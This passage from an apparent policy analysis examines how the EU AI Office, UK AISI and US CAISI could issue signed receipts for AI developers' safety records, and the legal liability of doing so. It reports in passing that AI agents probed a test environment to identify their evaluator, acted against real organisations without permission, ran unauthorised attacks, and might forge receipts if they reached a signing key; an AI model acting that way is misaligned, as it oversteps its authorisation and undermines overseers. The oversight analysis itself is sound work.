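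On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. It asked how many incidents had happened, which of them affected Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed. By 9 November, every company that had received the safety questions had answered. Virkkunen said that the Commission received incident reports but lacked a full picture, and that it had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that she also said companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. Countersigning a company's records would not help with incidents that the company itself has missed.

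Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reported in October that the Commission had not found a breach or imposed a sanction. The following month, three civil society groups told EU leaders in a letter that the most demanding duties still rested on providers' own declarations. The letter, summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), urged the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about evaluation results and computing power. The Commission is working on its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It may have too few staff for the work, a concern that Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* also raises.

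### Checking a reply against an earlier filing

Suppose the AI Office hears the accusation about the 3 March record in September and asks the company for the record, the raw test outputs and the relevant part of its log. It could check the reply in four steps:

1. Compare the model version, score and number of tasks in the record with those in the Model Report of 10 March.
2. Look for the report's five sample outputs among the raw outputs, where they should appear unchanged.
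3. If the company lodged a checkpoint with the report, recalculate it from the log.
4. Run the test again on the same version of the model, if the company still has it.

A mismatch in the first two steps would mean that the March filing or the September reply is wrong. The reason might be innocent, such as a scoring error that the company corrected, but a later update to the Model Report should then describe the correction.

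Five samples are too few to reveal much about the test itself. If 10% of the model's outputs were dangerous, the chance that five random samples would include none of them is

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

so more often than not the samples would look clean. With 50 samples the chance falls to about 0.5%. The company also makes the "random" selection. A better method would be for the company to put every output into a Merkle tree and lodge the root by 10 March. The AI Office would then pick 50 outputs, and the company would have to produce each one with an inclusion proof. It could not swap an awkward output for a harmless one, because it would have committed to all of them before it knew which ones the AI Office would choose.

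Officials can make the same comparison with answers to November's incident questions. If a company lists 30 incidents and the AI Office has received reports on five, officials can ask about the other 25, though some may have been too minor to report. They could also compare the company's answer with the figure of more than 80 that OpenAI reportedly gave California.

### Providers that did not sign

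Meta was not on the Commission's list of signatories in April 2026. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the one relevant to these filings. A provider that hasn't signed has the same duties under the Act but can show in another adequate way that it meets them.

A provider that hasn't signed the Code hasn't promised to file a Model Report by the release date, report incidents within a fixed number of days or keep records for the Code's retention periods. If the company in the 3 March example had not signed, the AI Office might have only the company's notification of the model on 10 March. It could still demand the test record in September, under threat of a fine, but it would have no earlier filing to compare with the reply. The power to demand documents is therefore a much weaker check on dates than it first appears. The AI Office could partly make up for this by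 sending non-signatories a request before each release it knows about.

### Whether the AI Office should countersign

The AI Office would be a convenient countersigner. Providers already send it documents, and it could accept nightly checkpoints through the same channel. It could also demand the log behind a checkpoint without waiting for a court or another agency to open it. Neither the Act nor the Code's delivery rules mention checkpoints, so for now providers would have to send them voluntarily. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter recommended reviewing the Code regularly, perhaps every two years, and a review could add a requirement to send checkpoints.

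The Commission investigates providers, decides whether they broke the law and fines them, so it could end up relying on its own testimony in its own case. This would happen if it accused the company of backdating the record, and its main evidence was that the checkpoint the Commission signed on 19 March didn't cover it. The company could challenge the decision in the EU courts, but the 2026 regulation excludes the Commission's internal documents from the file that an accused provider may see. If the signing server's records counted as internal documents, the company might be unable to examine how the Commission arrived at the date.

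A countersignature could also make enforcement harder. The company might cite it as evidence that the AI Office had accepted the record. Officials who had helped to improve a Model Report might also hesitate to call it false later. This is a real possibility because the European Commission, in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its first choice of tool.

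Providers might respond to mandatory filing by writing less down. A hash normally lets a company prove when a record existed without revealing it, but the AI Office could order the company to reveal the record the next day. Lawyers might therefore advise staff to keep doubts out of the log, making it less candid even though its dates were more reliable.

These objections weigh much more heavily against endorsement than against receipts. The AI Office can't alter a company's record without changing its hash, and it can't plausibly deny receiving a file if the company has its signed receipt. It could in theory put the wrong time on the receipt, but a qualified timestamp from an outside provider would prevent that. The Commission's dates already have legal force in evaluations and fining proceedings, where a document counts as received on the day the Commission sends its acknowledgement. That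 rule is convenient for officials but imprecise for dating, since a file that arrives on Friday evening may count as received on Monday. A receipt should give the actual time of arrival and the file's hash.

Countersigning checkpoints falls somewhere in between. If a label says the signature confirms only the continuity check, nobody at the AI Office has to judge the company's safety. It is harder to decide what officials should do if the check fails and the server does not sign. An ordinary witness can keep the failed request until someone asks about it, but the AI Office would have possible evidence of misconduct by a company it supervises. It would have to decide whether to investigate what might be only a botched software update.

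## The UK AI Security Institute and the US CAISI as voluntary witnesses

The AI Office would be an awkward countersigner because it can fine the companies whose records it signs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) avoid this problem because they can't fine anyone, but they also can't demand documents. Companies give them models voluntarily, often before release, and could stop.

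### Status and powers

The British government set up AISI in 2023 to test the most advanced AI models. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* notes that it was part of the science department, which no longer exists. AISI advises other parts of government and works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, but it has no direct regulatory powers, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. A House of Commons committee also concluded that AISI lacks these powers and that its work depends on voluntary cooperation, as Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reported.

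CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the US Department of Commerce. Transformer reported that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to CAISI. It was called the US AI Safety Institute at the end of 2024, and by October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It announced its newest agreements with developers under the name CAISI.

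### What the agreements provide

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships. The agreements let it test models before and after release. Developers frequently supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed. Officials from other agencies may take part in the testing, some of which can happen in classified settings. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that remained unreleased.

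AISI announced a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025. Its agreement with Microsoft came out on the same day as CAISI's announcement and covers tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards. AISI also works with OpenAI and Anthropic. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*.

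CAISI's announcement doesn't mention receipts or how long CAISI keeps what a developer gives it. A witness service would probably need new terms, but they would be a small addition, because a company that hands over a model without its safeguards already trusts the institute with something far more dangerous than a hash.

CAISI soon took its announcement off its website because White House officials told it to, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The text survives because a press-release service had republished it, and *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) had reported its terms the day after it appeared. A developer that relied on a notice on a government website to date its records could lose its evidence in the same way, so a signed receipt in its own files would be safer.

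### What AISI's evaluations already date

AISI publishes some of its test results, and each publication is a dated public statement about a model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes how well an Anthropic model could hack. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It could not complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower.

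Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, according to AISI's post. The post was online by 14 April, when the software developer Willison (2026) linked to it on his blog, so Anthropic had given AISI access by then. A law firm's summary, Stephenson Harwood's *that mythos moment what really happened and why it matters*, describes that access as early. But the post doesn't give the date access began or indicate whether AISI had finished its tests by 7 April, so it can't show what Anthropic knew about AISI's results when it announced the model.

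The post also identifies the model only by name. In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that it finished the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. If a company's safety framework had set its danger threshold at completing Cooling Tower, the newer version would have crossed it and the April version would not, but a record that used only the name could refer to either.

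The model's hash would identify exactly which version a record describes, which the scores can't do. The two versions completed the 32-step attack a combined nine times in 20 attempts. If they were equally capable, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes about 37% of the time.

The timing of AISI's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is clearer. AISI tested the model before its release and published the evaluation afterwards, on 28 September 2026. Astra completed an attack on software it had no permission to touch in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The article doesn't give the date AISI received the model or a version identifier. AISI had also switched off the filters meant to block such attacks, so it did not test the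 product exactly as customers would use it.

The Astra result is valuable because it came from AISI rather than the developer. OpenAI reported that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, while AISI's simulations suggested the opposite. Both findings could be right, since they come from different tests, but an investigator with only OpenAI's records would not have known about AISI's finding.

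AISI tested Astra again for a report it published on 1 December. Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into a well-defended simulated network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). This is good evidence of what Astra can do, but it can't show what OpenAI knew when it released the model three months earlier.

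### A signed receipt at handover

AISI or CAISI could date records much more precisely by signing a receipt whenever a developer hands over a model and its safety documents. Suppose the company in the 3 March example gives AISI its model on 24 February, so that AISI can test it before the release on 10 March. The handover could work like this:

1. The company lists the model, the settings for the test, its safety framework and its safety records so far, with a hash for each item.
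2. AISI recalculates the hash of every file it has received and marks any hash that it couldn't check.
3. AISI signs the list, the time of arrival and a sentence stating that it has not assessed the documents.
4. The company and AISI each keep a copy of the signed receipt.

AISI might not be able to check the model's own hash. If AISI sends questions over the internet to a model on the company's servers, it never holds the weights. The hash would then be only the company's dated claim, though an investigator could later check it against the stored weights. The security chip that Sokolov tested might help, because it can measure which model a machine is running.

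The signing key would need its own computer, because AISI works with models that are good at hacking, and a model that reached the key could forge receipts. In an experiment AISI described in April, an AI agent in a supposedly isolated environment worked out the institute's name and part of the timeline of its research. AISI later disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations without permission.

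A more basic problem with the 24 February receipt is that it predates the 3 March record. Outside testers need time before a release, so a developer will often hand over a model before its own staff have reached their final judgement. The developer would have to send that judgement separately, and the result would depend on when it was sent.

| When AISI receives the record | What the receipt shows | Does it answer the September accusation? |
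|---|---|---|
| 24 February, with the model | Nothing about the record, which staff have not written yet | No |
| Evening of 3 March | The record existed on 3 March | Yes |
| 9 March | The record existed before the release, but staff could have written it that morning | Yes, though the exact date stays open |
| 20 March | The record existed ten days after the release | No |

A receipt issued the day before each release would therefore be more useful than one issued at handover. It would also cover any records staff made while AISI was testing the model. Nightly checkpoints would be more precise, but a developer that already meets AISI's testers several times before a release may accept a second receipt more readily.

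The two receipts could tie the judgement to a version of the model. If the model's hash differs between the lists of 24 February and 9 March, the company changed the model in between, and the second list shows which version it was about to release. Models do change like this in practice. In November 2025, for example, AISI reported on tests of a "pre-release snapshot" of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 for alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developer intends. The company could send one more hash on the day of release, so that anyone with access to the weights could confirm that it had released the version its staff judged.

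AISI's own test results would do little to show when a company wrote its record. Suppose AISI finds the model below the threshold and tells the company on 8 March. If the company then invents its record on 20 March, it can make the record agree with AISI's findings in every detail. The agreement would support the company's judgement, but only the receipt could show that the company had reached it before the release.

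### Models that the institutes never receive

Neither institute can sign for a model that the developer doesn't submit. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to AISI, the first time AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to the model.

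Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic launched several more models, and the White House asked both companies to keep their new models from AISI until US officials had reviewed them. Politico first reported the request and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. On 12 October, Narayan announced that AISI would again be able to test leading models before release. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that testing had resumed with models including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

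Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to approved US organisations, so the missing AISI evaluation is no sign that the company was hiding anything from the public. But an outsider who saw only that AISI had no receipt could not tell this case from one in which a company avoided AISI because it feared the results, which is why De Zoete's letter was useful. AISI could go further and publish a short dated notice, with the developer's explanation, whenever a major model comes out that it has not received.

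AISI could also accept hashes for models that it isn't allowed to test. The White House wanted to control access to the models, and nobody can run a model from its hash. On 1 September, Anthropic could have sent AISI the hashes of Mythos 5.1 and of its safety records without giving AISI access to either. If AISI issued receipts separately from testing, it could keep dating a company's records during a dispute over access, as long as the company was willing to send the hashes.

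Pre-release testing would still miss some important models. AISI said in 2024 that it focused on systems likely to match or surpass the most capable ones available, so it may never see a weaker model that causes harm. OpenAI never planned to release the model that broke into the Medicare portal, so a receipt tied to pre-release testing would not have covered that model or shown when OpenAI discovered the breach.

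### Technical skill and existing trust

AISI has a strong technical record. It has tested models' hacking skills since 2023, so it can compare a new model with many earlier ones. Transformer found that OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list vulnerabilities discovered by AISI, but none by CAISI. CAISI also has respected researchers, though it is much smaller.

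Most of this skill is irrelevant to signing a receipt, which a server can do. The skill would help AISI decide what to put on the list, since a tester knows that a safety result means little without the exact model version and test settings. It would matter far more if AISI endorsed a record.

Trust is the better reason to choose the institutes. They already have agreements with the developers, secure ways to receive models and staff who speak to the companies regularly. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reported that De Zoete credited AISI's access to its "trusted relationships". An institute could start a trial with one willing company in weeks, but changing SB 53 or the EU's Code would take much longer.

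### Goodwill, candour and certification

A voluntary witness is least effective for the companies that most need one, because a company that expected to rewrite its records would decline receipts. Careful companies would ask for them as protection against false accusations. Narayan told Reuters that the British government may regulate if voluntary arrangements stop protecting the public. That threat gives companies a reason to cooperate with AISI in general, but not necessarily to accept a service that could expose them.

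One practical way to reduce this problem is for a company to announce that it will send AISI its safety records before every release. AISI could then confirm publicly, each time, whether the company had done so. The company could still withdraw, but the public would be able to see that it had.

Receipts might also make developers less open with the institutes, as mandatory filing might with the AI Office. An engineer who can now send AISI a rough note about a worrying result might have to wait while lawyers review it. The risk is smaller than with the AI Office because AISI can't order a company to produce the record behind a hash, but courts or freedom-of-information requests might still force an institute to disclose its files. The institutes could limit the harm by issuing receipts only for formal records.

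The US federal law against false statements can cover documents that a company gives CAISI voluntarily. The threat of prosecution makes those documents more credible, but it also gives a cautious lawyer a reason to send CAISI less.

Certification is a harder problem, because the public may read any signature from a safety institute as approval. AISI attaches caveats to its results, but a company's press office could easily leave them out. In the December test, for example, AISI had turned off some Windows security features, and Help Net Security reported that a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Failing that test would not have shown that a model was safe, and a receipt for the company's own records would have been even weaker evidence of safety.

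Clear wording on the receipt would help, as would the separate "seen" and "validated" signatures that Syta and colleagues suggested, but neither can remove a conflict of interest. Like AI Office staff who have worked on a Model Report, AISI might be slow to question a safeguard it had helped to design. In October it also published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an unsanctioned attack during AISI's testing. If anyone disputed when that attack came to light, AISI would be a party to the dispute, and its own records would need an outside witness.

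### Political control in the United States

CAISI's position became less stable during 2026. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. In June officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put a new executive order into effect. In July AISI still published the two institutes' joint assessment of the AI model Kimi K3 on its blog.

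In October, the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official cited poor coordination with the Commerce Department as a reason. The following month, two former officials said staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). CAISI had no permanent director at the time. Some critics feared officials might alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry, while others thought being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money.

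Receipts would withstand this pressure better than endorsements, for the same reasons as at the AI Office. Officials could still order CAISI to stop issuing receipts, but developers would keep the ones they already had. CAISI's name changes create a small technical risk. Each new name may need a new certificate for the signing key, and staff could invalidate earlier receipts if they revoke the old certificate carelessly.

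Adding AISI as another witness would help only partly. The institutes answer to different governments, but the events of September showed that the US government can influence what American companies send to AISI, so both institutes might fail as witnesses at the same time.

### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. By 8 November, the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies, according to the AP.

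The accord leaves CAISI's role unclear. If companies hire outside auditors, those auditors may produce much of the evidence that CAISI would otherwise have gathered. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked what role government testing would play in that case. CAISI could, for example, receive each auditor's report and sign for its hash. This would prevent a company from quietly replacing an unfavourable audit, and CAISI would not have to repeat the auditor's work. The companies and their auditors could agree to this without a new law.

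On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group that coordinates federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. Trump named no one from CAISI or the Commerce Department among the leaders in his announcement, as quoted in AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).

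The Force could still affect CAISI's role as a witness. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, it will review how companies report breaches, hacks and other incidents to the government. Its report is due within 120 days, which would be early February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. The Force could recommend that CAISI receive incident reports. If that led to federal reporting rules at least as strict as those in California's SB 53, Cal OES could let developers follow the federal rules instead.

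But the Force's charter calls for improvements under existing authorities, so its recommendations may not give CAISI any power to demand records. Developers may also hesitate to give CAISI candid documents if they think the documents could reach the Federal Trade Commission, a member of the Force that enforces consumer protection law.

### Bills before the UK Parliament

The UK government promised in July 2024 to legislate on the most powerful AI models. About 20 months later it had not produced a bill, a delay that Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech* (2026) criticised. In autumn 2026, Parliament was considering two bills relevant to AISI, but neither was likely to make it a regulator.

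The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill has the better chance of becoming law. Lord Tarassenko proposed three amendments on statutory powers for AISI while the bill was in the House of Lords. The government resisted a separate proposal for a single regulator. In October, Narayan said ministers would amend the bill to cover reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses.

The other is a private member's bill that Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced in September. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill would prohibit artificial superintelligence, defined as AI that can seriously damage the UK's security by overpowering or evading human authorities. It would also restrict the resources needed to build such systems. The bill was due for its second reading on 13 November, but it had no government backing, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon,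 While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* describes it as unlikely to get much further.

The Commons committee that examined AISI's position wants the government to introduce a broader AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session. Its plan would create a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could require independent checks of developers' safety claims and stop a release. AISI would supply technical evidence. This division would suit a witness service well, because AISI could hold a company's checkpoints while the regulator demanded the log. The regulator would then not have to rely on its own signature when enforcing the law.

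Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, warned in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the government's narrower plan for incident reporting might cover only the victims of an attack, meaning the operators of essential services, and not AI developers. A victim's report would give investigators a date that did not come from the developer. But the victim would have to notice the attack first, and in the Medicare case the Australian government learned of the breach from OpenAI.

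## Liability for signing or receiving a record

Before any of the four bodies signs a developer's record, its lawyers will ask whether someone could sue over the signature. The argument that someone could has five premises:

1. The signature asserts something.
2. Other people rely on the assertion.
3. The body owes those people a duty of care.
4. No immunity protects the body.
5. Those people suffer a loss because the assertion was wrong.

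A claim for damages requires all five of these conditions to be true, and an endorsement could meet them all. A countersignature on a bare hash asserts so little that few people could lose money by believing it.

### What the signature asserts and who relies on it

Suppose the company in the 3 March example releases its model, and a criminal uses it to break into a hospital's network. The company had wrongly placed the model below the danger threshold in its record, and the hospital sues the public body that signed the record.

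If the body countersigned only a checkpoint, it asserted that the log existed that evening and extended the previous version, both of which are still true. The hospital would have to show that the body got the time or the continuity check wrong, and neither mistake would have helped the criminal. If the body endorsed the record, it wrongly told people that the model was below the threshold.

An investor might buy shares in an AI company because a government institute had called its model safe, but is very unlikely to buy them because a file existed on a particular date. The people who rely on the date are mostly courts, regulators and the parties to a dispute, and they usually do so after the damage has occurred.

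American law recognises a duty to take care with information. The Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of the law, makes a business or professional liable for careless information in some circumstances. As quoted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), the Restatement requires the people who suffer the loss to be those the information was meant to guide, and the loss to arise in the kind of transaction it was meant to influence. The nearest precedent for a timestamp is *Glanzer v. Shepard*, a New York case about public weighers who certified the wrong weight for some goods at a seller's request and had to compensate the buyer who overpaid.

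A timestamp is much like a certificate of weight. A private timestamping company that set its clock wrong could owe compensation to someone who lost money because of the wrong date. So a hash-only countersignature can carry a duty of care, but it would cover the time, the hash and the continuity check, not the safety of the model.

### CAISI and the Federal Tort Claims Act

Nobody can sue the US government for damages unless it has consented. The Federal Tort Claims Act gives that consent for negligence by federal employees if a private person who did the same thing would be liable under state law. Breaking a federal duty is not enough by itself, as the Eleventh Circuit explained in *Zelaya v. United States* (2015). CAISI could rely on two of the Act's exceptions.

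The first covers claims arising out of misrepresentation. In 1957 the Neustadts bought a house in Virginia for $24,000 after the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) had appraised it at $22,750. Within a month the walls and ceilings cracked because the clay under the house was shifting. A trial judge found that a careful appraiser would have warned them of serious defects, and awarded them $8,000. The Supreme Court reversed the award, holding that the exception covers careless statements as well as deliberate lies. It applied even though the couple called their claim one of negligent inspection, because they had lost money by relying on what the FHA told them.

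An investor who lost money by trusting CAISI's signature would face the same obstacle, whether CAISI had stamped the wrong time or endorsed a dangerous model. Lower courts had already dismissed claims over a mistaken government estimate of oil reserves and over healthy cattle that federal inspectors had reported as diseased.

The government loses this protection when it does more than make statements. In *Block v. Neal* (1983), Neal had borrowed from a federal agency to build a house. An official inspected the work three times and reported nothing wrong, but the heat pump then proved faulty and a fuller inspection found 13 more defects. The U.S. Supreme Court didn't decide whether Neal should win, but it held that the misrepresentation exception did not bar her claim, because she was complaining that the agency had supervised the builder carelessly.

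CAISI would be in the FHA's position if it only tested a model and reported the result. It would be closer to the position of Neal's lender if its staff undertook to make sure the developer repaired a faulty safeguard before release.

The other exception protects discretionary functions. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Berkovitz et al. v. United States* (1988), a court first asks whether the employee had any choice. If so, it asks whether the choice involved public policy, such as how to divide inspectors' time between manufacturers. At two months old, Kevan Berkovitz contracted polio from an oral vaccine and was left almost completely paralysed. His family alleged that federal officials had licensed the vaccine without first receiving test data that the manufacturer had to submit. The exception didn't cover that allegation, because the rules gave officials no choice but to wait for the data.

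An endorsement would usually qualify as discretionary, since experts must decide which tests to run and how much risk is acceptable. A countersignature might not, because an employee could break a fixed rule in issuing it, for example by overriding the server when CAISI's rules require a valid consistency proof before it signs. The strict rules that make a countersignature useful as evidence would therefore remove one of CAISI's two protections, though it would still have the misrepresentation exception against claims for financial loss.

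### Cal OES and the California Government Code

Section 815 of California's Government Code makes a public entity liable only where a statute provides for it. Section 815.2 makes the entity liable when its employees are negligent at work, but other sections restrict that liability. Section 818.8, the most useful of these for a witness, protects the entity from liability for an employee's misrepresentation, even an intentional one. Section 822.2 gives the employee the same protection, except in cases of actual fraud, corruption or malice.

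These sections would probably defeat an investor's claim over a wrong timestamp or a mistaken endorsement, but they protect less reliably against claims when someone is physically hurt. In *Johnson v. State of California* (1968), officials had placed a violent teenager with a foster mother without warning her, and he attacked her. The state's supreme court let her sue, and read section 818.8 as covering only financial and commercial losses.

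Cal OES might have further protection if it began to approve models. Section 818.4 covers decisions to grant or refuse a licence or certificate that the law leaves to officials. Section 818.6 covers careless inspections of other people's property for safety hazards, but it is uncertain whether a court would treat testing an AI model as inspecting property.

### AISI and the English law of negligence

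AISI is part of the government, so a claimant would sue the Crown. The Crown Proceedings Act 1947 generally makes the Crown liable for its employees' negligence, as a private employer would be. English law has no general exception for official misstatements, so AISI's best defence would be that it owed the claimant no duty of care.

*Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990) supports that defence for a receipt. Caparo had bought shares in a company after reading its audited accounts, which allegedly showed a profit when the company had made a loss. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty as an investor. They had audited the accounts to help shareholders oversee the company, but Caparo had used the accounts to decide what to buy. AISI would issue a receipt to show when a record arrived, so someone who used it to judge a model's safety would likewise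 be using it for a purpose AISI did not intend.

*Marc Rich v Bishop Rock Marine* (1995) may help AISI defend a claim over an endorsement. A surveyor from a classification society, a body that sets standards for ships and inspects them, let a cracked vessel sail after temporary repairs, and it sank within days. The House of Lords held that the society owed no duty to the owners of the lost cargo, partly because it was a non-profit body that worked for safety at sea, and the threat of lawsuits might make it more defensive. AISI could make much the same argument about its own work.

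But *Marc Rich* concerned lost property. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had certified a light aircraft as fit to fly owed a duty to an injured passenger. If AISI declared a model safe and someone died, the family's lawyers would cite *Perrett* first. The UK Supreme Court has since told judges to rely more on earlier cases and less on their own sense of what is fair, so courts would find it harder to dismiss the tension between the two rulings.

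A claimant could also allege misfeasance in public office, which requires bad faith. Depositors in BCCI, a bank that collapsed in 1991, accused the Bank of England of this because the Banking Act 1987 shielded the Bank from negligence claims. In *Three Rivers District Council v Bank of England*, the House of Lords required proof that officials had either intended to injure someone or known, or recklessly ignored the risk, that they were acting unlawfully and would probably cause loss. An AISI employee's honest mistake about a model would not meet that test, but knowingly signing a false date for a friend at a developer might.

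### The AI Office and Article 340

Under Article 340 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), the EU must make good the damage that its institutions and staff cause in their work. The Court of Justice set the usual conditions in *Bergaderm* (2000). The claimant must show:

- a breach of a rule that is meant to give rights to individuals
- a breach that is sufficiently serious
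- a direct causal link between the breach and the damage

When an institution has wide discretion, a breach is serious only if the institution manifestly and gravely disregarded the limits of that discretion, but when it has little or no discretion, an ordinary breach may be enough. Endorsing a model would involve a lot of judgement, so the hospital would have to show an extreme error. Signing only valid checkpoints involves no judgement, so one wrong signature by a server might count as a serious breach. As in the United States, the law protects a mechanical act less than an expert opinion, though a mechanical act can go wrong in far fewer ways.

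No rule currently obliges the AI Office to countersign anything, so the hospital would have difficulty meeting the first condition. It would also struggle to meet the third, because the developer decided to release the model and a criminal decided to misuse it.

### A warning in the files

A body that only receives records could instead be accused of having a warning in its files and doing nothing. Investors accused the SEC of this after the collapse of Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme, in which he paid earlier investors with later investors' money. In *Molchatsky v. United States* (2013), the investors counted about eight complaints to the SEC over 16 years.

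The Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Dichter-Mad Family Partners v. United States* (2013) recounts allegations about how the SEC handled some of the complaints it received about Madoff. In May 2000, an industry analyst, Harry Markopolos, gave the SEC's Boston office an eight-page complaint about Madoff's reported returns. A staff member said he had forwarded it to New York, but he hadn't. Markopolos sent a second complaint in March 2001, which did reach New York, but an enforcement lawyer there rejected it after one day.

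Madoff's investors sued over the SEC's conduct in at least three federal circuits and lost each time. The Second Circuit wrote of its "antipathy for the SEC's conduct", but no rule required the SEC to investigate a particular complaint, and the discretionary-function exception protects policy decisions such as where to send investigators. The Ninth Circuit investors also relied on instructions in the SEC's enforcement manual. The court found that almost none of these were mandatory and that the few mandatory ones had not caused the losses. Justia's *Baer v. United States* (2013) gives similar reasons for the Third Circuit's decision.

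In *Zelaya*, victims of another Ponzi scheme, run by Allen Stanford, relied on a stricter rule, a statute saying that the SEC "shall immediately notify" an investor-protection body if a broker was approaching financial difficulty. They alleged that the SEC had suspected Stanford since 1997 but took no action until 2009. The Eleventh Circuit still dismissed their claim, because the misrepresentation exception covers failing to pass on information as well as making a false statement. The Fifth Circuit (2014) upheld the dismissal of another Stanford suit because the SEC's conduct was discretionary.

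A federal body that ignored a developer's incident report would therefore be unlikely to owe anything for financial losses, however badly it behaved. Someone with a physical injury might have a stronger claim if the body had failed to take a specific step that Congress ordered, as in the polio case. Even then, the claimant would have to find a matching duty in state law.

California's rules allow slightly more scope for liability. Section 818.2 of the Government Code protects a public entity from liability for failing to enforce a law. But section 815.6 makes it liable if it fails to carry out a mandatory duty designed to prevent a particular kind of injury and that injury results, unless it made a reasonable effort to carry out the duty. SB 53 requires Cal OES to review developers' incident reports. If Cal OES left a report of a dangerous model unread for a month and the model then injured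 someone, the victim could argue that Cal OES had failed in that duty. Causation would be hard to prove, because Cal OES has no power to stop a model. It would be easier to prove if the legislature adopted the emergency shutdown power that Newsom's agency recommended in November.

In England, a public body usually has no duty to protect people from harm caused by somebody else. It may acquire one if it takes responsibility for a particular person's safety or makes the danger worse, but issuing a receipt for a developer's safety record does neither.

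A body that holds only a hash has the simplest defence, because it could not have read the warning. A body that holds readable files loses that defence, and its receipts would show when it received each warning. The Madoff investors built their case largely from the SEC inspector general's 450-page report on the complaints about Madoff.

### A false record, an outage and a stolen key

The hospital's claim is an example of the first failure, a countersigned record that proves false. If the body signed only the hash, the claim should fail in all four legal systems, because nothing the body asserted was wrong. If it endorsed the record, the outcome depends on the type of loss. The misrepresentation rules would probably bar the hospital's claim against CAISI or Cal OES for its repair bills. If a patient died while the hospital's systems were down, those rules would protect the agencies less,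 and in England *Perrett* would help the family. The family would still have to show that the endorsement caused the death, and it did not if the company was free to release the model without it and would have done so.

Now suppose the record was true, and the company sent its checkpoint at 6 pm on 3 March, but the body's server was down until 11 March. In September the company loses a large contract because it cannot prove that it made its judgement before the release, and it sues the body.

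A US agency would find an outage harder to defend than a false record, because the agency has told nobody anything untrue. The Supreme Court drew a similar distinction in *Neustadt* when it discussed an earlier case in which a ship ran aground after the Coast Guard allegedly failed to maintain a lighthouse lamp. The Court said that such a claim does not arise out of misrepresentation. *Zelaya* describes two cases in which federal employees mishandled life-insurance forms and the intended beneficiaries went unpaid. The misrepresentation exception didn't apply in those cases either, because the clerical error itself had caused the loss.

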